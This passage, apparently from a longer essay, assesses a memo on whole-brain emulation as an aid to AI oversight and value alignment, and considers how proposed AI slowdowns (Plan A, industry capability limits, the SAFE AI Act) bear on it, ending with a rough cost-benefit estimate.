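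The memo adds that developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model, and will have put far more work into shaping and testing it. This objection is weaker, because developers could also read every number in an emulation and restart it from a saved state to repeat a test. They would have much less practice at interpreting what they saw, but they would know from long experience what humans tend to want. That experience would be useful only if the emulation was accurate, so the case for trusting emulations depends heavily on modelling plasticity correctly.

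Emulated overseers might also seem more legitimate to the public, or more predictable, than AI ones. According to the memo, neither reason is convincing, because living people could do the overseeing with AI tools, and engineers could deliberately build limits into an AI.

### A human starting point, or a human reference

A more ambitious plan is to start with a faithful emulation and gradually make it more intelligent, in the hope that the resulting superintelligence keeps its human values. Upgrading a brain without changing its character would be hard. The plan would also require every AI developer to stop improving systems that were already better than the emulation and easier to upgrade, because any developer who continued would reach superintelligence first.

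Using an emulation as a reference for human values would be much cheaper. AI developers could study how a human mind weighs one thing against another and train their systems to match. Running one emulation for a year would cost $350 million, which a large AI company could afford. An emulation would also allow experiments that are impossible on living people, such as giving the same person the same choice a hundred times, with no memory of the previous times.

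But one person's values are not humanity's, and scanning a more representative group would kill every member who wasn't already dead. Language models have learned a great deal about human morality from human writing, and psychologists can interview living people. Neuroscientists may also discover how the brain produces motives such as compassion long before they can emulate a whole person. An emulation would probably add something to what we learn in these ways, but it would come too late to guide the design of the first AGI.

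Some philosophers hope for a "long reflection", in which people think for centuries about what to value before making irreversible choices. This is the hardest task to give emulations, although they seem suited to it because they need not age. Errors in plasticity would have centuries to build up, and nobody could check the result against a living person. Emulations running at five times real time would also take 200 calendar years to complete a thousand years of reflection.

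### Waiting for emulation

Apart from a modest contribution to the study of values, all these uses require AI development to slow down long enough for emulations to catch up. The best-developed proposal for such a slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list rather than a prediction. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years, after a cautious decade in which researchers learn to control it. Meanwhile, economic growth roughly doubles every year.

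A decade would be plenty of time for the emulation project the memo describes but too little for Schons's, which would not emulate a human until the late 2040s. Emulation would therefore fit into Plan A only if the permitted AI were strong enough to transform laboratory work but too weak to be dangerous. Brain research would also have to be kept from anyone trying to evade the ban, since partial results could help them build AI.

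On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Within days, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

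The proposal makes a coordinated slowdown more plausible than it was when only outsiders were asking for one. It would help emulation less than a full pause would, because a limit set above human ability would still allow AI that outperforms every emulation at a tiny fraction of the cost. Emulations would matter only if companies failed for a year or more to show adequate safeguards by other means, and if their agreement lasted that long.

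The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate METR currently measures, time horizons would grow about 32-fold in those 18 months. Unlike Plan A's treaty, the bill also could not by itself hold back developers in China.

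Hanson would probably not welcome a pause strict enough to give emulation its best chance. In the interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he said his biggest worry about the future was a world system competent enough to enforce rules that prevent further growth. Enforcing such a pause would require some of the same powers.

The memo estimates what it would be worth to prepare for a pause by funding emulation now. Suppose a pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months to build after AGI, and earlier spending saves Δ months. The chance that the saving makes the difference is roughly:

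Δ × h × e^(−hT)

The memo expects $100 million spent before AGI to save only about 0.3 months, because AGI would redo most of the work. With T at 12 months, the chance that this saving lets emulations arrive before a pause ends is at most 0.9%, reached when the pause lasts 12 months on average. The memo lowers this to 0.3% to allow for less convenient timing. It then assumes a 1% chance that the world agrees on a pause in which emulations would be useful. It also assumes that having them in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplied together, these estimates imply that $100 million would reduce the risk by 0.0003 percentage points.

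Each of these inputs is a guess, and the 1% could be several times too low if proposals like those of late 2026 gain support. But the calculation measures the benefit of starting early, not of having emulations. A ten-year pause would leave time to build them with or without the extra 0.3 months.
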